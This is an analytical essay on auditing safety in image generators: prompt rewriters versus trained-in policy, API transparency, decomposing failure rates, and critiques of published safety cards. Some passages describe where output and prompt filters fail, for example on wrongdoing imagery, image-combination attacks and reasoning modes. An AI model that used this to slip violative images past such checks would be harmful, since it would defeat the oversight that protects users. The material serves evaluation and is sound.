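Anyone who can compare the request with the refined prompt can see what the rewriter changed. If "LeBron James" became "a professional basketball player", the rewriter removed the name. The two texts don't show why. A rewriter might add the word "Japanese" because of an instruction, because the user mentioned Kyoto earlier in the conversation, or because its own training made the word likely. An auditor therefore also needs the instructions and the conversation. The auditor should check the picture too, because early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whose names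 the rewriter had removed.

A rewriter like POET, which learned from judged pictures, has no written content rule, but people can still read its refined prompts. With PromptSafe's learned vectors, people can read neither a content rule nor a refined prompt.

These records help only if the developer keeps them. If each picture's request, refined prompt and version numbers took 2 KB, a service generating 4 billion pictures a week would add about 8 terabytes a week, which is manageable for a company of that size. Privacy is a better reason than storage not to keep them, because the log would contain every user's requests.

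### What a test of the weights can show

A developer that trains a policy into the weights can keep the preference pairs, the labelling guidelines and the training code. These records show what the developer was aiming for, but not what the generator learned. AlignGuard's self-harm adapter, for example, did no better on self-harm than the other six adapters.

It is also hard to tell whether the training affected a particular picture, because the same weights produce every picture. The developer can redraw the picture with the reference model, using the same prompt and seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). If the reference model draws a vet in a bloody apron and the trained model draws the vet in a clean apron, the training probably made the difference. One pair of pictures is weak evidence, so the developer should repeat the comparison with many seeds.

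Measuring the failure rate takes repeated testing, which anyone can do if the weights are public. A tester can publish the prompts, seeds, generation settings and judging rules, and identify the exact weights file. Someone else can then generate nearly the same images and dispute particular judgments, instead of just accepting or rejecting the overall failure rate.

Hosted services can offer repeatable tests too. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) reproduced pictures on Alibaba's service to within 0.55 grey levels, on a scale that normally has 256, by fixing the seed. OpenAI lists size, quality and file format among the options for its image generation tool, but not a seed.

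### What OpenAI and Google return

As of November 2026, the Responses API is one of two ways app builders can use OpenAI's image generators. In it, a general language model such as GPT-6 Astra handles the conversation and calls the generator as a tool. OpenAI says that the language model automatically revises the prompt and that the reply includes the new text in a field called "revised_prompt".

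In OpenAI's example, the request is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the request left slightly unclear, and makes both animals "cute and friendly". An app's builder can see both changes, but the app's users can see them only if the builder displays them. The revised prompt doesn't include any instructions that led the language model to make these changes.

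OpenAI's Image API sends a prompt to the image model without a separate conversation model. Its reference page, *Images*, states that GPT image models don't return a revised prompt through this API. This could mean that nothing revises the prompt or that OpenAI doesn't show the revision. DALL·E 3 returned a revised prompt, according to Docs.rs' *openai-client-base 0.12.0*, the documentation for a third-party programming library, but OpenAI retired that model in May 2026.

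The Image API lets builders choose a dated version of some generators, such as the Images 2.5 model from September 8, 2026, which helps establish which version was in use. But the API's reply doesn't include the version of the safety filters, so a test of the same generator a month later may involve different filters without the reply showing it.

When OpenAI blocks a request, the error message may show whether the input or the output triggered the block and name a broad category such as harassment. The message omits the filters' internal labels and scores, according to *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for app builders. OpenAI also recommends that most apps keep the main message to users generic, so the person whose request failed will usually learn less than the builder.

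Google's Gemini 3 image models generate reasoning before they produce the final image. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* states that this is on by default and that developers can't turn it off in the API. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning but may not get one. *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of Google's documentation, states that a simple request may return only a cryptographic signature, and that some kinds of reasoning content, such as images, may have no text summary. In *Unable to check thoughts with gemini-3-pro-image-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a single user of a preview version reported that no reasoning appeared when they requested only an image, even with Google's own sample code.

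Even a complete summary would be weaker evidence than a refined prompt, because it can leave out the word an auditor is looking for and may not be the text used to generate the image.

### Taking a hosted service apart

An outsider who sends unsafe requests to a hosted service sees only the combined result of its rewriter, generator and filters. The share of requests that return a violative picture is

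$$(1-q)\; v\; (1-d)$$

where $q$ is the share of requests that the service blocks before drawing, $v$ is the share of drawn pictures that are violative, and $d$ is the share of those that the output filter catches. A result of 1% could come from a service that blocks 60% of requests, draws violative pictures for half of the rest and catches 95% of them. It could equally come from one that blocks no requests, draws violative pictures 2% of the time and catches half of them. The second service has a much safer rewriter or generator, and would be far less dangerous if its filters stopped working.

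OpenAI's error messages let a tester separate some of these quantities. Suppose that out of 1,000 unsafe requests, the service blocks 600 at the input and 300 at the output, and returns 95 acceptable pictures and five violative ones. If all 300 pictures blocked at the output were violative, the system produced 305 violative pictures in 400 attempts, or 76%, and the output filter caught 98% of them. If 100 of the blocked pictures were harmless, the rate falls to 51%, although the filter still caught 98% of the violative pictures. The tester never sees the blocked pictures and so can't tell which rate is right.

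Either way, $v$ still combines the rewriter with the generator. To separate them, a tester needs to turn the rewriter off, which Alibaba's service allows. Chu and colleagues did this in a test of reasoning. They gave each system a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, along with a fixed instruction to complete the task. With the rewriter off, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro answered none of the questions correctly. With the rewriter on and the same picture, instruction and seed, it answered 91.7% correctly. Another Alibaba generator, Wan2.6-Image, went from 0% to 81.7%. The percentages are consistent with only 60 questions per system, but the increases are so large that the rewriter was almost certainly responsible. A tester could measure a rewriter's effect on safety by running unsafe prompts with it on and off.

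Chu and colleagues could not test OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 (which scored 98.0%) or Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image (94.1%) without a language model, because they could not turn it off in either system. Nobody outside the two companies can tell from these scores how well the image generators would have done alone.

With OpenAI's models, a tester could send the same prompts through the Responses API and the Image API, or keep the generator fixed and change the language model that calls it. The first comparison isolates the effect of prompt rewriting only if the Image API does no hidden rewriting and both routes use the same filters, and neither condition is safe to assume. When outside testers examined DALL·E 3, the API and ChatGPT had different safeguards in some cases and could give different results.

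Without seeds, a tester also has to compare failure rates over many pictures. A tester needs about 2,300 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. At gpt-image-2's medium price, the 4,600 pictures would cost about $245, and looking at each for ten seconds would take 13 hours. A university or newspaper could afford that, but the test would still only measure the failure rate of the whole service.

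### Published safety documents as evidence

Outsiders therefore depend heavily on what developers publish. The four safety documents below differ in what they let a reader check.

| | DALL·E 3 (2023) | FLUX.2 (February 2026) | Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Images 2.5 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 500 prompts in each of two tests for public figures | About 3,800 prompts | 3,112 prompts | Number left blank |
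| Rates by layer | For public figures | No | Yes | No |
| Rates by policy area | For a few risks | No | No | Yes, for nine areas |
| Significance tests | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who judged the pictures | Classifiers, GPT-4 and people | People | Automated grader | Automated grader |
| Outside testers | 16 named people | Cinder | One unnamed expert, on biological risks | None mentioned |
| Prompts released | Some examples | None | None | None |
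| Public weights | No | Yes | No | No |

The Images 2.0 card reports how many policy-violating pictures the prompt check and the image check each caught, so a reader can redo the arithmetic. The card separates these two outer filters from the rest of the system, but not the rewriter from the generator.

The Images 2.5 card, by contrast, gives results by policy area, which reveal large differences that an average would hide. With Sunburst, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, 87.7% of the hate prompts led to a safe picture, compared with 10.4% of the sexual prompts. The service blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, so its protection there depends mostly on filters. But OpenAI doesn't separate requests blocked before drawing from pictures blocked afterwards, so a reader can't tell how often the generator would have drawn the sexual content.

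OpenAI compared the new models with Images 2.0 using McNemar's test, which suits two systems tested on the same prompts. It ignores prompts on which both systems had the same outcome and tests whether the remaining prompts favor one system more than chance would explain. The share of prompts that led to a policy-violating picture on screen fell from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with Sunburst, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

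OpenAI did not give the number of prompts, as DataNorth's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5* also notes, but the percentages are consistent with 3,112, the number in the Images 2.0 card. In that case, the rates would represent 51 and 34 pictures. If no prompt failed with both models, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The results by policy area are even less certain. The extremism results are consistent with a test set of as few as 39 prompts. Sunburst let through no violative pictures in that area, but a model with a true failure rate of 7% would also have about a 6% chance of no failures on 39 prompts.

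OpenAI made 60 comparisons with Images 2.0 and marked 12 as significant, without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so some of the improvements are probably real. All 12 concern how often the system drew a safe picture or blocked a request, not how often users were shown pictures that violated policy.

The two cards also give different rates for Images 2.0. In April, OpenAI reported that about 0.9% of the test pictures in instant mode violated its policies and got past the filters, and the rate in thinking mode was similar. In September, it reported 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards, but it doesn't explain the difference. A reader who compared Sunburst's 1.09% with the April figure would conclude that the newer model was slightly worse.

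The DALL·E 3 card is older but in some ways more informative. It describes the main rewriting rules, shows example requests beside their refined prompts, and reports error rates for its filter for racy pictures. The filter's final version caught 93.9% of the racy pictures from the early trial and 50 of 64 especially hard ones, but wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless pictures in another test set. Neither of the 2026 cards gives a false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many acceptable pictures the newer filters block.

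The FLUX.2 account from Black Forest Labs has the most independent judges but gives only relative failure rates. The model's weights are public, so a reader who doubts the results for adult intimate imagery can write new prompts and measure an absolute rate. Most people could not lawfully repeat the tests for child sexual abuse material, so they have to rely on the company and its tester for those results.

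None of the developers released its full set of prompts. Releasing them would let others repeat the tests, but it would also give attackers a ready-made list and let developers train their models on the test prompts. A developer could instead give the prompts to an outside auditor, who could run them on each new version and publish the counts.

### A complaint about ethnicity

Suppose a user asks for "four vets having lunch" and complains that the service made all four look East Asian. The rewriter may have added the description, or the generator may have supplied it. These records would help to settle the cause:

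| Record | If the policy is in the prompt | If the policy is in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and user settings | Show whether the user mentioned anything relevant | Show the same |
| Rewriter's instructions, with their date | Show whether a rule called for added ethnicities | Don't exist |
| Refined prompt | Shows whether the rewriter added one | Doesn't exist |
| Generator version and seed | Let the developer redraw the picture | Do the same |
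| Reference model | Not needed | Shows what the generator drew before the training |
| Preference pairs and labelling guidelines | Needed only if the rewriter learned from them | Show what the training rewarded |

If the system uses a rewriter, the developer should read the refined prompt first. If it describes four East Asian vets, the rewriter added the ethnicity, and its instructions and the conversation may show why. If it describes only one vet as Japanese, the generator probably applied that to the others too, as DALL·E 3 did with the violinist and the guitarist. The developer can check by deleting "Japanese" and regenerating the image with the same seed. If the refined prompt mentions no ethnicity, the generator added it, perhaps because of another word, such as the name of a dish.

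If the policy is in the weights and there is no rewriter, the developer has no text to inspect and has to run an experiment. The developer could generate 200 pictures from the user's prompt with the trained generator and 200 with the reference model. People who don't know which model made each picture would then label how the vets look. Preferably, several people would label each picture, since they may disagree.

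If all four vets look East Asian in 10% of the reference model's pictures and 40% of the trained model's, roughly three in four such pictures from the trained model wouldn't have occurred without the training. That makes the training the likely cause of the user's picture but doesn't prove it. If the rate is 40% for both models, the cause lies in the generator's earlier training.

The preference pairs might explain an increase in pictures of East Asian people. The labellers may have followed a guideline about variety, or may have preferred sharper pictures that happened to show East Asian people more often. In the second case, searching the company's policies for a rule about ethnicity would find nothing, because no one wrote one.

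The user can check very little alone. If the picture came from an app that uses OpenAI's Responses API, the app's builder can look up the revised prompt if the app saved it. The Image API doesn't return a revised prompt, and a summary of Gemini's reasoning may not mention the vets' appearance. Google's explanation of Gemini's German soldiers didn't include any refined prompts, which could have shown whether the app was adding words about ethnicity.

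## Do models that reason before drawing still need a separate rewriter?

A model that reasons in text before drawing still needs a rewriting step, because current generators can rarely work out an answer that the prompt leaves unstated. The rewriter doesn't have to be a separate model. At least one unified multimodal model writes refined prompts about as useful as those of a far larger language model, but it draws well from them only when the reasoning behind them is left out of its input. The evidence on safety is thinner and comes mostly from OpenAI, whose reasoning mode drew far fewer policy-violating images, but about the same share got past the filters.

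### Generators write an answer but don't work it out

Chu and colleagues designed their question cards to find out where the reasoning happens. The cards cover six kinds of task: copying a string, applying a rule to a word, picking a word from a short passage, answering a question about colored shapes, doing arithmetic and recalling a fact.

Alibaba's hosted generators failed every card when their rewriter was off. That alone doesn't show what the rewriter contributed, since a refined prompt also describes the card, the position of the box and the style of the lettering. With open image-editing models, Chu and colleagues could edit the refined prompt itself, so they deleted the answer and left the rest:

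| Generator | Fixed instruction | Refined prompt | Refined prompt, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 0% | 55.5% | 0% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |

After the deletion, the generators produced no correct answers. Some answers should still have been correct if the extra description had helped the generators reason. They had only been reproducing the rewriter's solution.

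The answer was often available inside the system. These generators use language models as text encoders, and when Chu and colleagues prompted the encoders like chatbots, the encoders answered at least 83% of the factual and arithmetic questions correctly. The researchers also decoded the vectors that Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder passes to the rest of the generator. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the first token of the correct answer was among the ten most likely, yet the generator wrote none of those answers.

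Further training barely helped. Chu and colleagues trained a LoRA for each task on cards with the answers filled in. The four generators learned to copy new strings 80% to 93% of the time, but they got at most 2% of the arithmetic and factual questions right, even on cards from the training set. Training a rewriter's effect into the generator, as Lin and colleagues did with PE-OPSD, may therefore work much less well when the detail missing from the short prompt is the answer to a sum.

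The obstacle seems to lie in how developers train generators, not in pictures themselves. Chu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch that take in and produce only pixels. One with 130 million parameters solved 78.6% of unseen word problems when it drew its working step by step over several frames, compared with 1.2% when it had to draw the answer at once. These are narrow, computer-generated puzzles on tiny canvases, so we can infer little from them about when a full-sized generator might do the same. Even here, the model needed to write out intermediate steps, though it did so in pixels.

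### A reasoning mode doesn't always help

In a unified multimodal model, the part that handles text can work out the answer before the model draws. Chu and colleagues tested four such models with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with the answer supplied in the prompt:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova | 18.7% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| InternVL-U | 0% | 12.0% | 1.3% |
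| BAGEL | 0% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| Emu3.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 27.0% |

SenseNova's 18.7% came mostly from copying strings, and it scored between 0% and 5% on the other tasks. Its reasoning mode did a rewriter's job well. With reasoning on, the written reasoning contained the correct answer for 290 of the 300 cards that the researchers inspected. The picture was correct for 287 of those 290 and for one of the other ten.

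The other three fail for different reasons. BAGEL, an open model from 2025, can usually solve the problems, since its text side answered 83% of the questions in a related test. But it seldom writes an answer on the card, even when the prompt gives the answer. InternVL-U reached the right answer about half the time but drew it correctly in only a quarter of those cases. In Emu3.5, the part that draws the picture doesn't receive the answer written by the reasoning mode.

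So a reasoning mode is weak evidence that a model can do without a rewriter. The result of the reasoning has to reach the component that generates the image, and that component has to be able to draw it.

### The refined prompt works better alone

BAGEL did much better in another test once researchers changed the input it used while drawing. For *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 prompts that imply a picture without describing it. A prompt in this style might say that six rabbits are in a vet's waiting room, two go home and another arrives, so the correct picture has five rabbits. Other prompts give computer code, rules for arranging objects, changes to an object's appearance, or clues to a piece of text.

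The model first reasons about the request $c$ in some working notes $h$, then ends with a refined prompt $c'$, such as "five rabbits in a vet's waiting room". Yang and colleagues compared three ways of drawing:

$$\text{direct: } p_\theta(x \mid c) \qquad \text{reasoning in context: } p_\theta(x \mid c, h, c') \qquad \text{refined prompt only: } p_\theta(x \mid c')$$

The normal reasoning mode of these models is the middle one, where the request and the notes stay in the model's context while it draws. These are the shares of correct pictures on a 500-prompt subset, for five of the eight models tested:

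| Model | Direct | Reasoning in context | Refined prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| ThinkMorph | 5.4% | 15.4% | 51.4% |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.2% |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 14.4% |

All eight models did best when given only the refined prompt, even though the reasoning in context already includes every word of that prompt. The reasoning was also usually correct. A language model that checked BAGEL's reasoning judged 93.4% of it correct.

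Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra text interferes with the drawing. In the rabbit example, the context would contain the numbers six, two and one as well as five. Length alone explains little of the gap, since repeating BAGEL's refined prompt four times, to about the length of a full set of notes, lowered accuracy only from 62.6% to 60.4%. They also measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of its context. While drawing, BAGEL gave the notes more than half as much weight as the refined prompt. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model could attend to the notes without the notes causing errors.

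The difference was largest for prompts that asked for a piece of text, where BAGEL went from 11% to 86%. It can evidently write the right words when its context contains little else. This may partly explain why it did so badly on Chu and colleagues' cards, where the question always stays in the context, although those cards also required the model to edit a picture, which UReason doesn't.

### Who should write the refined prompt?

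BAGEL draws best when given only a refined prompt, so a developer could have another model write that prompt. Yang and colleagues compared BAGEL's own refined prompts with those from three language models. BAGEL's prompts led to more correct pictures than those from Qwen2.5-7B, the language model BAGEL was built on. They worked about as well as those from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

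Even a perfect rewriter wouldn't have helped BAGEL much. When Yang and colleagues gave it refined prompts that people had checked against the correct answer, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 69.6%. In the remaining 30% of cases, BAGEL failed to draw what the prompt described, which no rewriter can fix.

BAGEL therefore doesn't need a separate rewriter for requests like these, but it does need to run in two separate stages. It writes the refined prompt, discards the request and the notes, and starts again with the refined prompt as its only input. The user's pictures then come from

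$$\sum_{c'} r_\theta(c' \mid c)\; p_\theta(x \mid c')$$

which is the formula for an ordinary rewriter and generator, except that both use the same parameters $\theta$. The developer saves the memory that a second model would take up, though not the time it takes to write the text.

Discarding the request is also risky, because if the refined prompt leaves out the rabbit's blue collar, the generator has no other source for that detail. Each UReason prompt has one checkable outcome, so the prompts test whether a model draws the correct number of rabbits but not whether it keeps all the incidental details in a long, detailed request.

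### Why one team kept a separate rewriter

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use a separate rewriter, the Prompt Enhancer, to do the reasoning for their generator, Swift-Image. Swift-Image came out in August 2026 in versions with 6 billion and 3 billion parameters. Their paper, *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, calls it "unified" because the same weights can both generate and edit pictures.

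The Prompt Enhancer rewrites simple requests immediately but reasons first when a request is ambiguous, needs specialist knowledge or involves a complicated layout. In both cases, the generator receives only the refined prompt, the arrangement that worked best in UReason.

For the harder training examples, the team first made the picture the user would want, then had a teacher model write a refined prompt from it. This let the Prompt Enhancer learn from plans that had already worked. The team then trained the Prompt Enhancer with reinforcement learning, keeping the generator frozen and giving each refined prompt two scores. One was for the text's factual accuracy, completeness and layout, and the other was for the picture the generator drew from it. POET scored only the pictures. Scoring the text as well can catch errors that look fine in the picture, such as a wrong date. The picture score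 can catch prompts that are correct but that the generator can't carry out.

These are the scores with and without the Prompt Enhancer. The first three rows are out of 5:

| Test | 6B, without | 6B, with | 3B, without | 3B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing that needs knowledge or planning (CPI-Intelligent) | 2.26 | 4.23 | 2.02 | 4.10 |
| Generation that needs expert knowledge (Pi-ExpertVerse-T2I) | 2.49 | 4.63 | 2.37 | 4.53 |
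| Average of five other editing tests | 4.16 | 4.33 | 4.15 | 4.31 |
| General image generation (Qwen-Image-Bench) | 51.10 | 56.33 | 49.31 | 55.37 |

On CPI-Intelligent, doubling the generator's size added 0.24 points, while adding the Prompt Enhancer to either version added about 2. The enhancer helped much less on the five other editing tests. A request to make a vet's scrubs green needs no reasoning, so rewriting it does little to improve the result. The biggest gains also come from tests that members of the Swift-Image team helped create, so an outside test might show smaller ones.

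Like POET's rewriters, the Prompt Enhancer can work with other generators. It raised JoyAI-Image-Edit-Plus's CPI-Intelligent score from 2.07 to 4.04, close to Swift-Image's score, but raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's only from 2.54 to 3.36.

Hu, Wang and colleagues didn't test Swift-Image with both a separate rewriter and built-in reasoning, so none of this shows that the rewriter is better. The closest comparison in their results comes from a different generator, Boogu-Image-0.1, whose editing model has a thinking version. On GEdit, a public editing test scored out of 10, the thinking version scored 0.29 points higher than the ordinary one. The Prompt Enhancer raised the larger Swift-Image's score by the same amount.

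Swift-Image's text encoder is a language model with 8 billion parameters. In principle, it could also write the refined prompts, as GPT-OSS does for Microsoft's Lens. The choice between one model and two then depends mostly on how much memory is available and how often the developer wants to update each part.

### Better understanding can make a generator less safe

All of these tests measure reasoning, and a model that reasons well about an innocent request can also reason well about a harmful one. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that multimodal language models tended to produce more unsafe images than diffusion models, partly because diffusion models often misunderstand abstract prompts. Some of the older generators' apparent safety came from such misunderstandings, and adding a reasoning step removes that protection.

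The language model might make up for this by refusing harmful requests, as chatbots do. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, tested how well this carries over to pictures, using 6,802 harmful test cases. Some asked for a picture, through a text prompt, an edit, a combination of two images or several rounds of editing. Others asked for text. The table shows how often judges found the output harmful, with a range across the tasks of each kind:

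| System | Picture tasks | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4–34.8% | 5.5–12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.5–53.9% | 26.5–36.4% |

GPT-5 also refused differently depending on whether the task called for text or a picture. Most text refusals came from the model itself, which wrote that it wouldn't help, while every picture refusal came from the system around the model, which blocked the request. What GPT-5 had learned about declining harmful requests in conversation didn't appear when the output was an image.

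The size of the gap is uncertain because the picture and text tasks targeted different harmful outputs, and the picture tasks may have been harder to refuse. The Gemini figures also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. Newer models weren't reliably safer either. Show-o2 produced harmful output more often than its predecessor, Show-o, on all four tasks that both could do.

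GPT-5 did worst when it had to combine two images, at 34.8%. In these cases each image and the instruction look harmless separately, but the combination is harmful. A rewriter that reads only the instruction cannot detect the harm. A reasoning model that reads the instruction and both images together has the information it needs to detect it, which is a reason to put the policy in that model, provided that it is trained to use that information.

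### What thinking mode changed in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI trained the model behind thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn harmful requests into safe ones instead of producing what the user asked for, a method it calls safe completions. It then tested instant mode and thinking mode on the same 3,112 prompts, all written to provoke images that violate its policies.

Thinking mode drew so few violative images on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to get enough of them to test its filters. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The filters here are the check on the prompt and the check on the images:

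| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violative and caught by the filters | 658 (96.1% of violative) | 406 (87.5% of violative) |
| Violative and missed by the filters | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode cut violative images by a factor of 3.3, but the share of them that the filters missed rose by a factor of 3.2, so almost as many got past the filters as before.

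The likely reason is that the reasoning model mostly avoids violations that the filters would have caught anyway. Scaled to 3,112 pictures, thinking mode's results correspond to about 208 violative images, of which the filters would have caught 182 and missed 26. That is 476 fewer caught images than in instant mode, but only one fewer missed image.

The separate results for the two filters support this explanation. The image check caught 87.3% of violative images in instant mode and 76.9% in thinking mode. The prompt check's catch rate fell much further, from 77.2% to 47.8%. If the reasoning model had already handled most of the openly harmful requests, the remaining failures would tend to come from innocently worded prompts, which a prompt check is less likely to catch.

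A developer therefore can't estimate the combined protection by multiplying the two rates. If the filters had still caught 96.1% of violative images in thinking mode, the ones they missed would have made up about 0.26% of all images, less than a third of the actual figure.

Thinking mode still has advantages. For about 21% of the prompts, instant mode drew a violative image that the filters would then have withheld. Thinking mode did so for about 6%, so more people got a picture they could use. If the filters failed completely, users would see violative images for 22.0% of these prompts in instant mode and 6.7% in thinking mode.

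OpenAI credits the safety training for the drop. That is plausible, but thinking mode differs from instant mode in other ways, such as its use of web search, and the card has no results for a thinking mode without the safety training. With only 27 missed images in instant mode, chance could easily hide a modest difference in what users would see.

### The policy moves into the reasoning model's weights

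In DALL·E 3, the rules for rewriting prompts were part of ChatGPT's instructions. In Images 2.0's thinking mode, at least part of the rewriting policy is in the reasoning model's parameters, $\phi$, which are distinct from the generator's parameters, $\theta$. If a user asks for a vet covered in gore, the reasoning model might write a refined prompt for a vet in clean scrubs bandaging a dog. The generator would draw this like any other prompt, so it needs no rule about gore.

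By the definitions used so far, this is still prompt-level alignment, because the policy affects the picture through text and $\theta$ does not change. As with a written rewriter, anyone who can read the refined prompt can see that the gore has been removed, although the user may see neither that prompt nor the reasoning. The protection is also lost if someone sends the original request straight to the generator. As with a retrained generator, however, there may be no sentence about gore to look up or edit, and a developer who wants a different rule has to retrain the model or add an instruction that overrides what it learned.

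The fine-tuned second rewriter that OpenAI tested for DALL·E 3 would have added a step to every request. A reasoning model already writes text before it draws, so safety training can use that existing step.

The distinction is less clear if the reasoning and the drawing share parameters, as they partly do in unified multimodal models. Changing $\phi$ would then also change some of $\theta$. Training a model to write safer refined prompts could alter how it draws an ordinary vet, so the developer would have to test for that as carefully as after any other retraining.

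### Sexual content still depends on the filters

A reasoning model doesn't take over the filters' work equally for every subject. The gap between hate and sexual prompts in OpenAI's results for Sunburst, from the Images 2.5 card, is part of a wider pattern. The table leaves out extremism and a mixed category:

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Violative picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
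| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

The low share of safe pictures for sexual prompts may reflect a choice by OpenAI more than a weakness in the model. If the service refuses a sexual request at the first check, the reasoning model cannot rewrite it. OpenAI may also prefer a refusal to a tamer picture when someone asks to undress a real person.

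By contrast, most wrongdoing prompts led to safe pictures, yet the category had the highest rate of violative pictures shown, more than five times the rate for sexual content. About 22% of the wrongdoing prompts that didn't produce a safe picture got past the filters, compared with 0.6% for sexual content. Nudity is easy to recognize in a finished image, but a forged document or a diagram for something illegal is harder for filters to catch because it may look much like a legitimate one.

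The card doesn't specify whether these tests used a reasoning mode, so the safe pictures can't all be attributed to rewriting. Some may be due to the generator's training, and in others the generator may have failed to capture the prompt's harmful meaning.

A separate policy rewriter could help most with sexual prompts, where it could turn some refusals into acceptable pictures. It would probably help less with prompts about wrongdoing, because the ones that get through have already passed every check OpenAI has, and another language model reading the same words could easily make the same mistakes. OpenAI could test this by adding a rewriter with written rules to one of these systems and rerunning the same prompts, but neither card reports such a test.
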